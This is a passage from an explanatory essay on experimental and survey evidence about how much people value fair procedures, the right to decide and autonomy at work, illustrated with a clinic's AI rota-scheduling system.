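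These surveys show which rules people like, but they don't isolate *d*, because different rules also give the shovels to different people. A price favours the rich and a queue favours those with time to spare, so a respondent who objects to a price rise may be objecting to who ends up with a shovel. Frey and colleagues answer that customers accept a higher price when the shop's own costs have risen, even though they pay more in that case too. But the two cases differ in the shop's profit as well as in the reason for the rise, and Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler themselves attributed the answers to a belief that buyers are entitled to the usual terms and firms to their usual profit.

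Jean-Robert Tyran and Dirk Engelmann studied behaviour instead of opinions in a laboratory market, where buyers boycotted sellers who had raised their prices. The boycotts often failed to hold prices down and were unprofitable for the buyers, so they were evidently willing to give up some money to act on their anger.

### Luck and merit

A cleaner comparison keeps the division of money fixed and varies only how it came about. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues did this in *Fairness Across the World* (2025) with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Two workers had done a job on an online platform, and one had earned $6 and the other nothing. A third person, the spectator, could leave the earnings alone, change them to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. Some spectators learned that a lottery had decided who got the money, and others that it had gone to the more productive worker. The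 choices had real consequences for the workers but did not affect the spectators.

The economists used the Gini coefficient to measure the inequality that spectators left in place. It runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything. With two workers, it is the difference between their earnings divided by the total, so the three options score 1, 0.5 and 0. The average was 0.366 when the money came from luck and 0.678 when it came from merit, according to *A global geography of justice*, an account of the study in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

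At a Gini of *G*, the worker who started with nothing receives 3(1 − *G*) dollars. That is $1.90 on average after a lottery and 97 cents after a contest of productivity, a difference of about 94 cents, or 16 per cent of the whole sum. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) reported draft results with a smaller difference in the Gini of 0.259, or 78 cents.

In another version of the lottery, half of any money the spectator took from the winner disappeared. The average Gini rose only to 0.417. By these figures, the source of the inequality affected the Gini about six times as much as the 50 per cent loss did (five times in the draft).

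The 94 cents is not the spectators' willingness to pay, because they were moving other people's money. It also isn't obvious that merit is a procedure, since a spectator may simply think that the more productive worker deserves more pay for doing more. But if people were rewarding contribution alone, they should care a great deal about the size of the lead. *Fairness in Winner-Takes-All Competitions* (2026), a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), covers experiments with more than 7,000 Americans. Most accepted extreme inequality even when the winner had only just beaten the runner-up, and the margin had a modest effect compared with the source of the inequality. People seem to accept the result of a contest partly because a contest produced it, much as they might accept the result of a lottery.

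Yet the spectators often undid the result of a fair lottery, whereas the players in Bolton and colleagues' experiment accepted one. Two differences probably explain this. Money divides easily, so the spectators didn't need a lottery to treat the workers equally, whereas Machina's mother can't cut the treat in half. The spectators also arrived after the draw, when, as Andreoni and colleagues found, people readily disregard its odds. Christmas Day off, like the treat, is harder to divide than the $6, but a clinic could still compensate the loser with New Year's Day off.

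The averages also hide large disagreements. In *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) distinguish egalitarians, who reject inequality from any source, meritocrats, who accept it only when it results from performance, and libertarians, who also accept it when it results from luck. Each spectator saw only one version, so the economists infer the shares by comparing groups. They count the share who equalise even after a contest as egalitarians, the share who accept inequality after a lottery as libertarians, and the remainder as meritocrats. The United States and Norway have similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States has more libertarians and Norway has more egalitarians.

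Harrs and Sterba (2025) found in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* that people who revealed different views of this kind in experimental games also differed widely in their support for taxes and transfers in the United States and five European countries.

Groups can differ in how much inequality they accept overall but give similar weight to its source. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) compared Americans in general with MBA students. The general population accepted a Gini coefficient of about 0.36 when inequality came from luck and 0.56 when it came from merit, while the students accepted 0.43 and 0.62. The students accepted more inequality in each case, but the difference between luck and merit was about 0.2 in both groups.

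Rankings of countries are less reliable. In the earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, merit raised the Gini that spectators accepted by about 20 percentage points in the United States and 15 in Norway. In the draft results for 60 countries, the effect was larger in Norway than in the United States. Spectators in the earlier experiment could move any amount of money, while those in the later one had three options, which may explain some of the reversal.

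The contrast between Norway and China is much larger. After a lottery, Norwegian spectators left the least inequality of any country and Chinese spectators the most. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the study, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance. The difference persists when the recipients are children. NHH's *Fair or Unfair?* describes an experiment in which two children did the same task but only one received a reward. Of the adults who could redistribute it, 62 per cent in Norway gave the children equal shares, compared with 19 per cent in Shanghai.

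Bertil Tungodden, one of the economists behind the global study, cautions in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that people in different countries may understand luck differently. In some cultures people believe that everything that happens has a meaning, and a spectator who believes this may not see a lottery as arbitrary.

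## Paying to decide for oneself

A hearing, a lottery and a contest all leave the people affected waiting for a result. The clinic's AI system could instead let the staff settle part of the rota themselves, for example by allowing each nurse to pick a day off from a list. Economists have tried to measure how much people would pay for this kind of control. Some study decision rights, meaning the authority to make a given choice, even if it also affects other people. Others study choice autonomy, which means making a choice about one's own outcomes instead of having someone else make it.

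The main difficulty is that people who choose for themselves usually get more of what they want. Suppose a nurse can have either Christmas Eve or New Year's Eve off, and values Christmas Eve at 10 and New Year's Eve at 6. If the nurse thinks the system is equally likely to pick either, leaving the decision to the system is worth 8 on average. The nurse should then pay up to 2 to choose, even without caring who makes the decision. If the nurse expects the system to pick Christmas Eve 95 per cent of the time, leaving it to the system is worth 9.8, and this reason to pay shrinks to 0.2. In general,

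willingness to pay to choose = (value of the best option − expected value of what the other would pick) + *d*

The part in brackets is the instrumental value of choosing, and *d* is again the value of the procedure. The instrumental value differs from person to person because it depends on people's tastes and on how far they trust whoever would otherwise decide. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, argue that surveys and records of everyday behaviour cannot separate the two values. For example, economists have explained the low earnings of some self-employed people by a taste for independence, but an earnings gap that nothing else explains may only reflect something nobody measured.

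Experimenters can get around this problem by measuring the instrumental value and subtracting it, or by offering people options they like equally, so that the instrumental value is zero.

### Keeping control of a project

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, estimated that value by subtraction. They gave each of their principals a decision right over a project and paired them with another subject, the agent. Whoever held the right chose between two versions of the project. In most games, one version was better for the principal and the other for the agent. The holder also chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which set the project's percentage chance of success. Effort cost the holder money, and the cost rose with the square of the effort.

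The agent committed to an effort level, and the principal, without seeing it, set the minimum effort required for the agent to get the right. If the agent's effort reached this minimum, the agent got the right, and otherwise the principal kept it. A principal does best by setting the minimum at the effort where she is indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up. With a lower minimum, she might lose the right when she would rather keep it, and with a higher one, she might keep it when she would rather give it up. Her best choice doesn't depend on her guess about the agent's effort, so the experimenters did not need to know that guess.

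In one of the ten games, a successful project pays the principal 220 points under her own version and 190 under the agent's, and a failed one pays 100. Effort of 60 costs her 36 points. If she keeps the right and chooses this effort, she gets 184 points with a 60 per cent chance and 64 otherwise:

0.6 × 184 + 0.4 × 64 = 136

If the agent holds the right and chooses an effort of 40, she bears no cost and receives

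0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136

A principal who cares only about her average winnings therefore names 40 as the minimum. If another principal names 60, she treats the 154 points she would get on average from an agent who works that hard as no better than the 136 she gets by keeping control. By this measure, the decision right is worth 18 points to her.

Comparing average payoffs is too crude for most people, who may dislike risk or care about what the agent earns. Bartling and colleagues added a second part to account for this. For each game, they turned the principal's own choices into two lotteries. The control lottery had the prizes and chances she faced if she kept the right to decide, and the delegation lottery had those she faced if the agent just met her minimum. She then saw all 20 lotteries in random order, with no mention of projects or agents, and named the sum she would accept in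 place of each. A random offer determined whether she got money or played the lottery, so it was best for her to answer honestly.

The principal had been indifferent between the two lotteries when one of them came with the decision right. If she now values the delegation lottery more, the right must have made up the difference:

value of control lottery + value of decision right = value of delegation lottery

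On average, principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7 per cent more than the control lotteries. Of the 69 principals, 83 per cent put a positive value on the right to decide and 16 per cent put a negative value on it. The average value was positive in all ten games.

The value of the decision right also grew with the stakes. Five of the games were copies of the other five with every payoff and cost doubled, and the right was worth about twice as much in them. The simple sum *u*(*x*) + *d* doesn't fit this result if *d* is a fixed amount, because *d* was roughly proportional to the stakes in these games. A nurse might then give up more for the right to choose a fortnight in August than for the right to choose a Tuesday in March, though doubling a laboratory payment is weak evidence about anything as important as a family holiday.

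Bartling and colleagues also considered whether people merely believe they are luckier when they are in charge. When principals were offered the chance to pay to roll the dice that settled their winnings, 91 per cent would pay nothing. The value principals placed on the decision right was also unrelated to how strongly they disliked losses, which counts against the idea that they simply hated giving up something they already had.

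### Choosing between equals

Before asking anyone to pay, Freundt and colleagues looked for two lotteries that each participant liked equally, so that deciding for oneself would have no instrumental value. Lottery A's terms stayed the same throughout, with a 75 per cent chance of 1,600 points and 600 otherwise, or 1,350 on average. Lottery B paid either 600 points or a larger prize, with equal chances. Someone who cares only about averages likes the two equally when the larger prize is 2,100, which makes B's average 1,350 as well. Someone who dislikes risk needs a prize above 2,100. Each participant made ten choices between A and B while a computer program adjusted the larger prize to find the amount at which they liked both equally and to check whether their answers were consistent.

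Participants then learned that one of their two matched lotteries would determine their pay, and that either they or another participant would pick it. They decided ten times whether to choose for themselves at a stated price or to delegate. Some prices were negative, meaning that participants received a bonus for choosing. The other participant received a fixed payment, so choosing gave nobody power over anyone else's earnings. Because the two lotteries were equally good, people who cared only about results should have refused to pay anything to choose and accepted any bonus for doing so.

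Across 1,422 people online, the average willingness to pay was 67 points, or 5.0 per cent of the lottery's expected value. This average combines two opposed groups. The 53.8 per cent who would pay to choose offered 184 points on average, about 14 per cent of the expected value. Another 27.1 per cent would pay not to choose, and they offered 119 points, or 9 per cent. The remaining 19.1 per cent were at zero. Weighting the groups by their size gives the overall figure:

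0.538 × 184 − 0.271 × 119 ≈ 67

The median was 12 points, less than 1 per cent of the expected value, so the typical participant cared very little about choosing. The average depends on a minority who cared a good deal.

The method relies on people being indifferent between the two lotteries. If someone slightly prefers lottery A, the right to pick it has some instrumental value. When Freundt and colleagues checked for this, they found that the 49 per cent of participants with the most consistent answers, and therefore the most precise points of indifference, would pay slightly more than the rest, at 5.6 per cent. Of the 743 participants who kept the choice and went on to make it, 49.3 per cent picked lottery A and 50.7 per cent lottery B. They also estimated that any remaining instrumental benefit was worth about 1 per cent of the lottery or less for people with reasonably consistent answers.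 The 5 per cent is therefore hard to explain as a preference for one of the lotteries, at least among the people they could measure. They left out another 370 whose answers gave no point of indifference.

Freundt and colleagues also compared willingness to pay with scores on five established questionnaires, on topics such as how much control people feel they have over their lives and how much they want. None of the scores was reliably related to willingness to pay. If the same is true at the clinic, a staff survey about autonomy would not identify the nurses who would give something up to choose their own days.

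Freundt and colleagues acknowledge another limit of measuring a price this way. Everyone in the experiment had to consider handing the choice to someone else. A person who paid to keep the choice might still have been happier if they had never been offered it and someone else had picked a lottery for them.

### Why one figure is three times the other

Part of the gap between 16.7 and 5.0 per cent arises because the economists calculate the percentages differently. Freundt and colleagues express theirs as a percentage of the lottery's average payout, whereas Bartling and colleagues compare the sums that people would accept in place of two lotteries. When they compared average payouts instead, the delegation lotteries were worth only 7.1 per cent more than the control lotteries. This is much closer to 5.0 per cent, but it ignores people's attitudes to risk, which the second part of the experiment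 was meant to account for.

The tasks also differ in what a person gets by keeping control. A principal runs a project, decides how hard to work on it and affects what the agent earns. A participant in the later experiment picks one of two lotteries and affects only their own pay. People probably value these two kinds of control differently. A senior nurse who writes the whole ward's rota is closer to the principal's position, and one who only picks their own day off is closer to the participant's.

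Freundt and colleagues add that their method does more to remove other motives, such as a dislike of unknown odds. Bartling and colleagues had argued that their design already dealt with this, because a principal who gave up the right to decide could do no worse than the delegation lottery. Neither experiment can settle the point, because the tasks differ in so many ways.

*The Control Premium* (2014), by David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler, reports an experiment in which people's pay depended on whether a quiz answer was correct. Participants could rely on their own answer or on another participant's. According to Bartling and colleagues, they relied on their own too often. Freundt and colleagues note that the premium for control was larger in that experiment than in their own. A quiz is closer to ordinary working life than a pair of lotteries, because people usually have some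 reason to trust their own judgement. But it also makes *d* harder to isolate, since the researcher has to know how likely people think each answer is to be right.

### Handing the choice to a coin

Because *d* is a difference, a positive value can mean either that people enjoy choosing or that they dislike having someone else choose for them. Freundt and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by replacing the other participant with a coin toss. They also repeated the original version with students in a laboratory in Fribourg, where the stakes were higher.

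| Willingness to pay to choose (Freundt and colleagues) | Instead of another person, online | Instead of another person, laboratory | Instead of a coin, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,422 | 123 | 195 |
| Average, in points | 67 | 43 | 33 |
| Average, as a share of expected value | 5.0% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| At zero | 19.1% | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Would pay not to choose | 27.1% | 22.8% | 31.3% |

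The laboratory average is lower than the online one, but the difference is not statistically reliable in such a small group. The drop with the coin is reliable. About half of what people would pay to keep the choice seems to come from not wanting another person to make it. Among those with the most consistent answers, the drop was steeper, from 76 points to 15, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, Freundt and colleagues ran the coin version more than a year after the original and with different recruits, so some of the drop could reflect who took part.

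Willingness to pay to choose or delegate may reflect people's attitudes to chance rather than autonomy. Earlier experiments found that a sizeable minority would pay to leave a close decision to chance, so some people who would pay to delegate may want a random draw. Others may be willing to pay to choose because they dislike randomness. Freundt and colleagues accept that their data cannot rule this out. But a dislike of randomness should apply at least as much to a coin as to a person, and people paid more to avoid the person. Something about depending on another person's decision therefore seems to matter as well.

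### Preferring a choice already made

An experiment in Germany gives a less favourable picture of choosing. In *The Value of Choice*, Grüner and Rohde (2022) analysed the answers of 3,984 members of a long-running survey panel drawn at random from the general population. Most chose among three coin-toss lotteries, which paid €9 or €11, €7 or €14, and €5 or €17. The experimenters paid 750 randomly selected people whatever their lottery produced.

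Grüner and Rohde asked some participants to pick one lottery from a list. For the others, they set one lottery apart, and participants could either accept it or move on and choose from the rest. Everyone could see every lottery from the start, so the two versions offered the same prizes. When a lottery came first in the list, 24 per cent of participants took it, compared with 38 per cent when it stood alone. If people cared only about the prizes, it should have been equally popular in both versions.

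Some of this increase could come from careless answers, because a person who clicks at random picks a given lottery out of three a third of the time but takes a lone option half the time. However, a large majority of participants would have to be careless to produce the whole gap, and the gap was almost the same when Grüner and Rohde left out the fastest quarter. To check whether people misjudge lotteries that appear as a group, they also gave a third of the sample a fourth lottery that combined the best features of two others. The lone option became more popular there too.

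Grüner and Rohde then estimated how much money people would need to receive, or would give up, to make the additional choice. The average value was negative, but about 41 per cent of people placed a positive value on choosing. The estimates ranged from −11 to 8 per cent of the payoffs. They depend more on assumptions than those of Freundt and colleagues, because each participant made only one decision about whether to choose again, and the spread comes from a statistical model that assumes a particular shape for the distribution.

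The German result need not contradict the other experiments, because the participants were giving up different things. Someone who delegates to another person loses control of the result, while someone who accepts the separate lottery has still decided to take it and only avoids a second decision. People can consistently want both to have the final say and to make as few decisions as possible. A nurse may be annoyed if the clinic's system fixes a day off without appeal, yet happily accept a day it suggests when the others remain available.

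Other research also suggests that people do not value having options for its own sake. Grüner and Rohde describe an experiment by Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux in which people put prices on sets of media websites, knowing they would later choose one site from the set they bought. On average they valued a set less than the best site in it, and only 25 to 30 per cent put a positive value on choice. People may have feared choosing badly later. That explanation applies less to the German survey, where participants could go back a page and at most one did.

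Whether people like choosing also depends on the options. In experiments by Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado, people more often took a route that involved another choice, even though the choice had no effect on their expected winnings. This preference disappeared when the results could include losses. Simona Botti and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a hypothetical result they had chosen, but not when they disliked all the options, though they still preferred to choose. Nobody wants many of the shifts on a holiday rota, so a nurse may insist on choosing between Christmas Day and New Year's Day and get no satisfaction from it.

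### Power, independence and self-reliance

Bartling and colleagues found that people valued decision rights significantly less in the games where principal and agent disagreed most about the two versions of the project. If people valued these rights because they enjoy power over others, we would expect the opposite, since some political scientists regard conflict as essential to power. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people are more comfortable making a decision when it also helps the other person. In an earlier experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, some people even gave away the right to choose between a fair and an unfair division of money.

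Some people may still enjoy power, but this makes it an unlikely explanation for most of the 16.7 per cent. The experiment by Freundt and colleagues supports this, because a majority would pay to choose even though choosing gave them no power over others. At the clinic, many nurses who would hate to decide which colleague works at Christmas may welcome the right to pick their own day off.

Independence from other people fits the coin result better, though it does not predict every kind of behaviour. In earlier surveys, some of Grüner and Rohde's participants had said it was very important to them to work independently or to realise their own ideas at work. Those who said either were no less likely than others to accept the lottery that stood apart. Participants on the political right were somewhat more likely to accept it than those on the left or in the centre. Grüner and Rohde had thought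 that the right's emphasis on personal responsibility might make them less likely to accept, and they suggest that right-leaning participants were more willing to defer to the experimenters.

The best evidence for self-reliance as a motive comes from a larger study, *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025). It measured how much the general population in nine countries values choosing, again excluding its instrumental value. The study found that the preference is widespread but varies greatly between countries. Within countries, people who place a higher value on self-reliance and personal identity have a stronger preference for choosing.

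Differences between the countries were related to power distance, a measure of how people see and feel about hierarchy, but not to standard measures of individualism. They also helped predict how far firms in a country leave decisions to lower-level managers. Nine countries are too few to establish either pattern, and Freundt and Herz call the link with power distance suggestive. Still, the results give reason not to assume that staff in a supposedly individualist country want to decide everything themselves.

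People may also support freedom of choice for others more consistently than they pay for their own. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options as spectators. An overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake, and most judged how much freedom a set offers by the number of options in it. A manager with this view might give staff a longer list of days to choose from, even though some of them would have paid for a shorter one.

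### Deciding as a team

Many workplace decisions belong to groups, and economists have often found that groups stick more closely to the financial result than individuals do. In a paper also titled *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) used the project game to test whether groups also put less value on a decision right for its own sake, and found no difference between pairs and individuals. They first repeated the game with 60 individual principals in Cologne and got an average of 17.0 per cent, almost exactly the original result. They then put 30 pairs in the principal's role. The partners could exchange messages for as long as they liked but had to agree on every answer, and the pairs' average was 17.6 per cent.

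The average combined two very different groups of pairs. After the experiment, Buffat and colleagues asked each partner whether they had felt excluded from the decisions and whether they had given up at some point. In 21 pairs, both partners answered no to both questions. These pairs valued the decision right at 8.6 per cent on average, and in four of the ten games the value they placed on it was too small to distinguish from zero. In the other nine pairs, at least one partner had felt excluded or given up, and the average value was 38.7 per cent.

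Nine pairs is a small sample for such a striking number, and the cause is uncertain. Quarrelling may make people less willing to give up a decision, or people who care a lot about control may quarrel more. The unhappy pairs also talked less before making proposals, so they may have considered their answers less carefully. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, nurses on a ward where holidays are easily agreed would readily let the clinic's system schedule them, and nurses on a ward where they argue about holidays every year would be the most reluctant to do so.

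## Autonomy at work and in self-employment

Laboratory subjects give up small sums for the right to choose, but some people seem to give up a good part of their income for it, year after year, by working for themselves. Suppose a physiotherapist makes $40,000 a year from her own practice and could earn $50,000 at the clinic, where the AI system would schedule her holidays. If she knows this and stays on her own, independence must be worth at least $10,000 a year to her, provided that nothing else about the two jobs matters. More generally,

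income as an employee − income when self-employed ≤ value of independence + value of everything else that differs

Economists call a pay gap that makes up for better or worse working conditions a compensating differential. Such a gap is appealing evidence that people value how outcomes are reached, because a physiotherapist who leaves a clinic for lower-paid self-employment gives up real money and has years to change her mind. But nobody observes what she would have earned at the clinic, and the gap may also reflect her hours, the risk of a bad year and how much tax she pays.

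### Staying in business for less money

Hamilton (2000), in *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, gave the best-known estimate of the earnings gap between self-employment and paid jobs, using an American household survey. Most entrepreneurs started out earning less than they could have as employees, and their earnings then grew more slowly. For people who had been in business for ten years, the median shortfall was 35 per cent. At that rate, someone who could earn $50,000 in a job would be giving up $17,500 a year.

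Hamilton found that the earnings gap could not be explained by weak, poorly paid employees moving into self-employment. The gap was similar across industries and across three measures of self-employment earnings. These figures may understate it, because employees' earnings excluded fringe benefits such as health insurance.

Overconfidence could also explain why some people give up income to work for themselves. A physiotherapist who overestimates how many patients she will attract loses income unintentionally, so her loss doesn't measure how much she values independence. *Slipping the surly bonds* models a taste for autonomy as an alternative to this explanation. Overconfidence more easily explains why people start a business than why they stay in one for ten years, though some owners may keep expecting the next year to be better.

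### More satisfied at the same income

Economists can also hold income fixed and look at how much people enjoy their work. In *Being independent raises happiness at work*, Benz and Frey used annual surveys that followed about 25,000 workers in West Germany and Britain. They compared each person's job satisfaction when self-employed with that person's satisfaction as an employee, so a naturally cheerful temperament could not explain the result. They also adjusted for income, working hours, time in the job and industry.

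People who became self-employed and stayed so gained 0.35 points in satisfaction in Germany, on a scale from 0 to 10, and also 0.35 points in Britain, on a different scale. Those who left self-employment for a lasting job showed no measurable drop. Employees who changed firms also became more satisfied, but by much less. In the West German comparison, they gained 0.14 points, compared with 0.41 for the newly self-employed.

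The surveys give good evidence that people enjoy independence, but they can't be used to put a monetary value on it. To match these gains in satisfaction, a person's income would have to rise to about 2.1 times its former level in the West German estimates and about 4,000 times in the British estimates. The British figure is absurd. Income has a very small measured effect on job satisfaction in the British data, and Benz and Frey acknowledge that self-employed people often report their incomes badly or not at all.

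East Germany offered a further test, because the socialist state had severely restricted self-employment. About 2 per cent of the workforce was self-employed in the state's last year, and more than 7 per cent by 1993. In 1990, people who had just become self-employed were about 1.5 points more satisfied with their work than employees, after adjusting for how satisfied they remembered being with life in 1985. Based on the percentages that Benz and Frey give, this newly self-employed group was only about two dozen people. The self-employed were also more satisfied in every later year, but by a smaller margin.

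### What the self-employed enjoy

Benz and Frey used a 1997 survey of roughly 16,000 people in 23 countries to find out what lies behind the difference. The survey measured job satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7. The self-employed were more satisfied in every country except New Zealand, where they were slightly less satisfied. The average gap was 0.40 points in Germany, 0.31 in the United States and 0.43 in Japan.

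Respondents had also rated seven aspects of their jobs, including security, income and whether they could work independently. Benz and Frey estimated the satisfaction gap between self-employed people and employees, then added these ratings to the regression one at a time. If adding a rating makes the gap disappear, differences in that aspect of the job largely explain the gap. The figures below are regression coefficients, so they show relative size, not points on the scale.

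| Estimated satisfaction gap | No rating added | "I can work independently" added | "My job is interesting" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| North America | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Japan | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

In Western Europe, independence accounts for about 90 per cent of the gap and interesting work for about 69 per cent. The two overlap, since these shares add up to well over 100 per cent. In North America they explain similar shares of the gap, and in Japan neither explains most of it.

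Benz and Frey credited autonomy alone in their working paper, *The Value of Autonomy*, but in the published article, *The value of doing what you like* (2008), they listed interesting jobs first and autonomy second. The order matters here because interesting work may simply be a better outcome. They reply that self-employed people have interesting work because they can choose their own tasks. But a choice that leads to better tasks has instrumental value, so this part of the gap doesn't belong in *d*, the value of the procedure itself.

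Hanglberger and Merz (2015), in *Does self-employment really raise job satisfaction?*, object to using people's ratings of their jobs to explain their job satisfaction, because people who like their jobs may rate every aspect of them highly. Benz and Frey had anticipated this objection. If general contentment were the cause, controlling for any of the ratings should shrink the satisfaction gap, but in Western Europe controlling for job security made it slightly larger. Results from objective measures are more mixed. Hanglberger and Merz cite a study of employees in 31 European countries in which objectively measured autonomy raised job satisfaction in Britain, Ireland, Scandinavia and continental Europe, but had no effect in southern and eastern Europe or Turkey.

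Benz and Frey also found that employees are less satisfied the larger their firm is. This fits a dislike of hierarchy, since large firms usually have more layers of management, but they also differ from small firms in many other ways.

### Who gains, and for how long

People who like independence are more likely to choose it, so comparing the self-employed with employees could overstate what an average nurse would gain from it. Fuchs-Schündeln (2009), in *On preferences for being self-employed*, used German reunification to assign each respondent a preference for independence that did not depend on the job they had chosen or on what they said about procedures. The self-employed were again more satisfied on average than employees with the same income and hours. "Independent types" gained a great deal from self-employment, while the most "hierarchical types" might have lost by it.

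Lindh (2004), in *Comment on Matthias Benz and Bruno S. Frey*, adds that some people are self-employed only because discrimination or a poor labour market keeps them out of ordinary jobs. Lindh also points out that employers can grant autonomy. The physiotherapist might happily join the clinic if it let her arrange her own appointments. Benz and Frey's results support this point, since working independently raised satisfaction about as much among employees as among the self-employed.

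The gain may not last. Hanglberger and Merz reanalysed the German survey with data up to 2009 and at first found that self-employment raised satisfaction by 0.59 points. That figure is the difference between a person's average satisfaction before and after the change. If people grow unhappy just before they leave a job and are pleased for a while after starting a new one, the difference will be positive even without a lasting change in satisfaction. When Hanglberger and Merz allowed for this pattern around every job change, including moves between employers, the effect of self-employment fell to 0.20 points and was no longer statistically significant. When they estimated a separate pattern for self-employment, satisfaction was higher for about three years and then returned to its old level.

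People also get used to things they would pay to keep. After five years on her own, the physiotherapist may rate her work no more highly than she did as an employee and still refuse to go back. But Benz and Frey detected no loss of satisfaction among the people in their surveys who did go back. This counts against the view that independence has a large and permanent value, though the people who went back may have been those it suited least. If the clinic lets staff choose their own days and their satisfaction rises in the first year, it should ask them again a few years later.

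### What the tax records show

In *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship*, Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2026) challenge the premise that people give up income to work for themselves. Using American tax records, they found that self-employed people earn significantly more on average than comparable employees, that their incomes grow faster, and that non-monetary motives play a limited role in the decision to become self-employed.

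The working-paper version covers 80 million people from 2000 to 2015. Bhandari and colleagues estimated how income changes with age for people who tried self-employment in those years and for people who mainly worked for others. At 25 the two groups earned about the same. By 55 those who had tried self-employment earned an average of $134,000 a year, in 2012 dollars, and those who mainly worked for others earned $79,000.

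Much of the apparent conflict between these results and Hamilton's comes from comparing a mean with a median. In the tax records, the self-employed had a mean income of $88,600, 57 per cent more than the $56,400 of employees. Their median income was $29,000, 30 per cent less than the employees' $41,400. A small number of very high incomes raises the mean but not the median. The typical self-employed person earns less in both sets of results, but the 30 per cent gap does not confirm Hamilton's 35 per cent, because the tax figures are not adjusted for differences between the two groups.

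Bhandari and colleagues then made the adjustment by comparing 2.8 million people who had been self-employed for at least 12 of the 16 years with employees who had the same education, skills, industry, sex, family situation and period of birth. Of the self-employed, 57 per cent had earned less than their counterparts. They averaged $37,800 a year and received only 16 per cent of the self-employed group's total income. The remaining 43 per cent, who had earned more than their counterparts, averaged $262,100 and received the other 84 per cent.

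Household surveys miss many of those dollars because their samples are small and they often cap the highest incomes to protect privacy. Among self-employed people with incomes above $100,000, the average was $218,000 in the Current Population Survey, the US government's main survey of workers, and $355,000 in the tax records. For employees, the two sources largely agreed. Professional services and health care contributed most to the mismatch, and Hamilton had left out lawyers and doctors because of doubts about how the survey recorded their incomes. Leaving out high earners also distorts a mean much more than a median, so the missing income does little to undermine Hamilton's figure.

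Tax records have the opposite weakness, because business owners hide income from the tax authorities. Audits suggest that sole proprietors, who own unincorporated businesses by themselves, fail to report about 55 per cent of what they earn. Bhandari and colleagues corrected for this by dividing every positive profit such owners reported by 0.45. A proprietor who declared $20,000 then counts as having earned about $44,000, which can be more than a comparable employee earns. With this correction, the proportion earning less than comparable employees fell from 57 to 37 per cent, and their share of the group's income fell from 16 to 10 per cent.

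The correction is crude, since it overstates the incomes of owners who report honestly. Counting fringe benefits, which make up nearly a quarter of employees' total compensation, would also raise employees' pay relative to that of the self-employed. Bhandari and colleagues expect this to change the result little, because few of the self-employed earned only slightly more than their counterparts. Even so, hidden income is large enough to affect the original inference. For example, a plumber who leaves a $50,000 job, declares $35,000 and keeps another $15,000 in cash has given up no income to be independent.

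### Counting people or counting dollars

Horwich (2025), summarising the research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Tax data reveal rewards and risks of self-employment*, writes that the high averages are evidence against the idea that entrepreneurs give up money for flexibility. This holds for most of the income. Someone designing a tax on business profits should care mainly about who receives the profits, and a group with 10 to 16 per cent of them won't affect the total much.

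A measure of how common a process preference is should count each person equally, whatever their income, because a nurse's wish to run her own day matters as much as a higher-paid surgeon's. By that count, between 37 and 57 per cent of the long-term self-employed fit the pattern of accepting lower pay for independence, depending on how much income they hide.

The evidence fits this explanation but does not prove it. Some self-employed people may have had no better offer, even though Bhandari and colleagues found that most people entering self-employment had earned more in their previous jobs than similar people who made the move later. Others may have gambled on earning more. A person deciding whether to open a practice doesn't know how much she will earn, but if the average income is higher, she could reasonably try it for the money alone. Bhandari and colleagues calculate that the rewards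 justify the risk for people with ordinary attitudes to risk, provided something protects them from the worst losses. The gamble explains why people start businesses better than it explains why they keep a poorly paid one for 12 years.

High earners may value independence too. A dentist who makes $260,000 in her own practice and could make $180,000 in someone else's might keep her practice even if it paid only $150,000. The left-hand side of the inequality at the start of this section is negative for her, so we can't use it to infer how much she would give up. The earnings gap can therefore miss a strong taste for independence among the successful and wrongly suggest one among people who were unlucky or had no alternative. The tax records weaken the claim that independence usually costs money, but they do not show that people place little value on it.

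### Asking for the price directly

Comparing wages among employees doesn't solve the problem, because people with scarce skills tend to get both better pay and better conditions. An earlier study, cited in the working-paper version of *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States* (Maestas, Mullen and colleagues, 2023), found that jobs with more autonomy paid more in the private sector and less in the public sector. Taken literally, the private-sector result would mean that employees there demand extra pay to accept autonomy.

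Maestas and colleagues avoided this by inventing the jobs themselves. They gave 1,815 American workers ten choices each between two hypothetical jobs, most of them based on the worker's own. Two features, drawn at random from a list that included control over one's schedule, autonomy, paid leave and physical effort, differed between the jobs. Pay also varied at random, by up to a quarter above or below the worker's current wage. The economists then assumed that people value a job according to

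value of job = β × feature + δ × ln(wage)

Here β measures how strongly the feature attracted people and δ how strongly pay did. A worker is indifferent when the gain from the feature exactly offsets the loss of pay, which gives

share of the wage a worker would give up = 1 − e^(−β/δ)

If β is about 9.3 per cent as large as δ, for example, the price is 8.9 per cent of the wage. According to the University of Oregon's *Study finds job perks may be worth more than a raise*, setting one's own schedule was worth this much, or about $2.66 an hour at the sample's average wage of $29.92. Ten days of paid leave, a substantial improvement in what workers get, were worth 16.4 per cent, so control over the schedule was worth a little more than half as much. Maestas and colleagues put the difference in value between a job with the worst version of every feature, including autonomy, and one with the best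 at 56 per cent of the wage.

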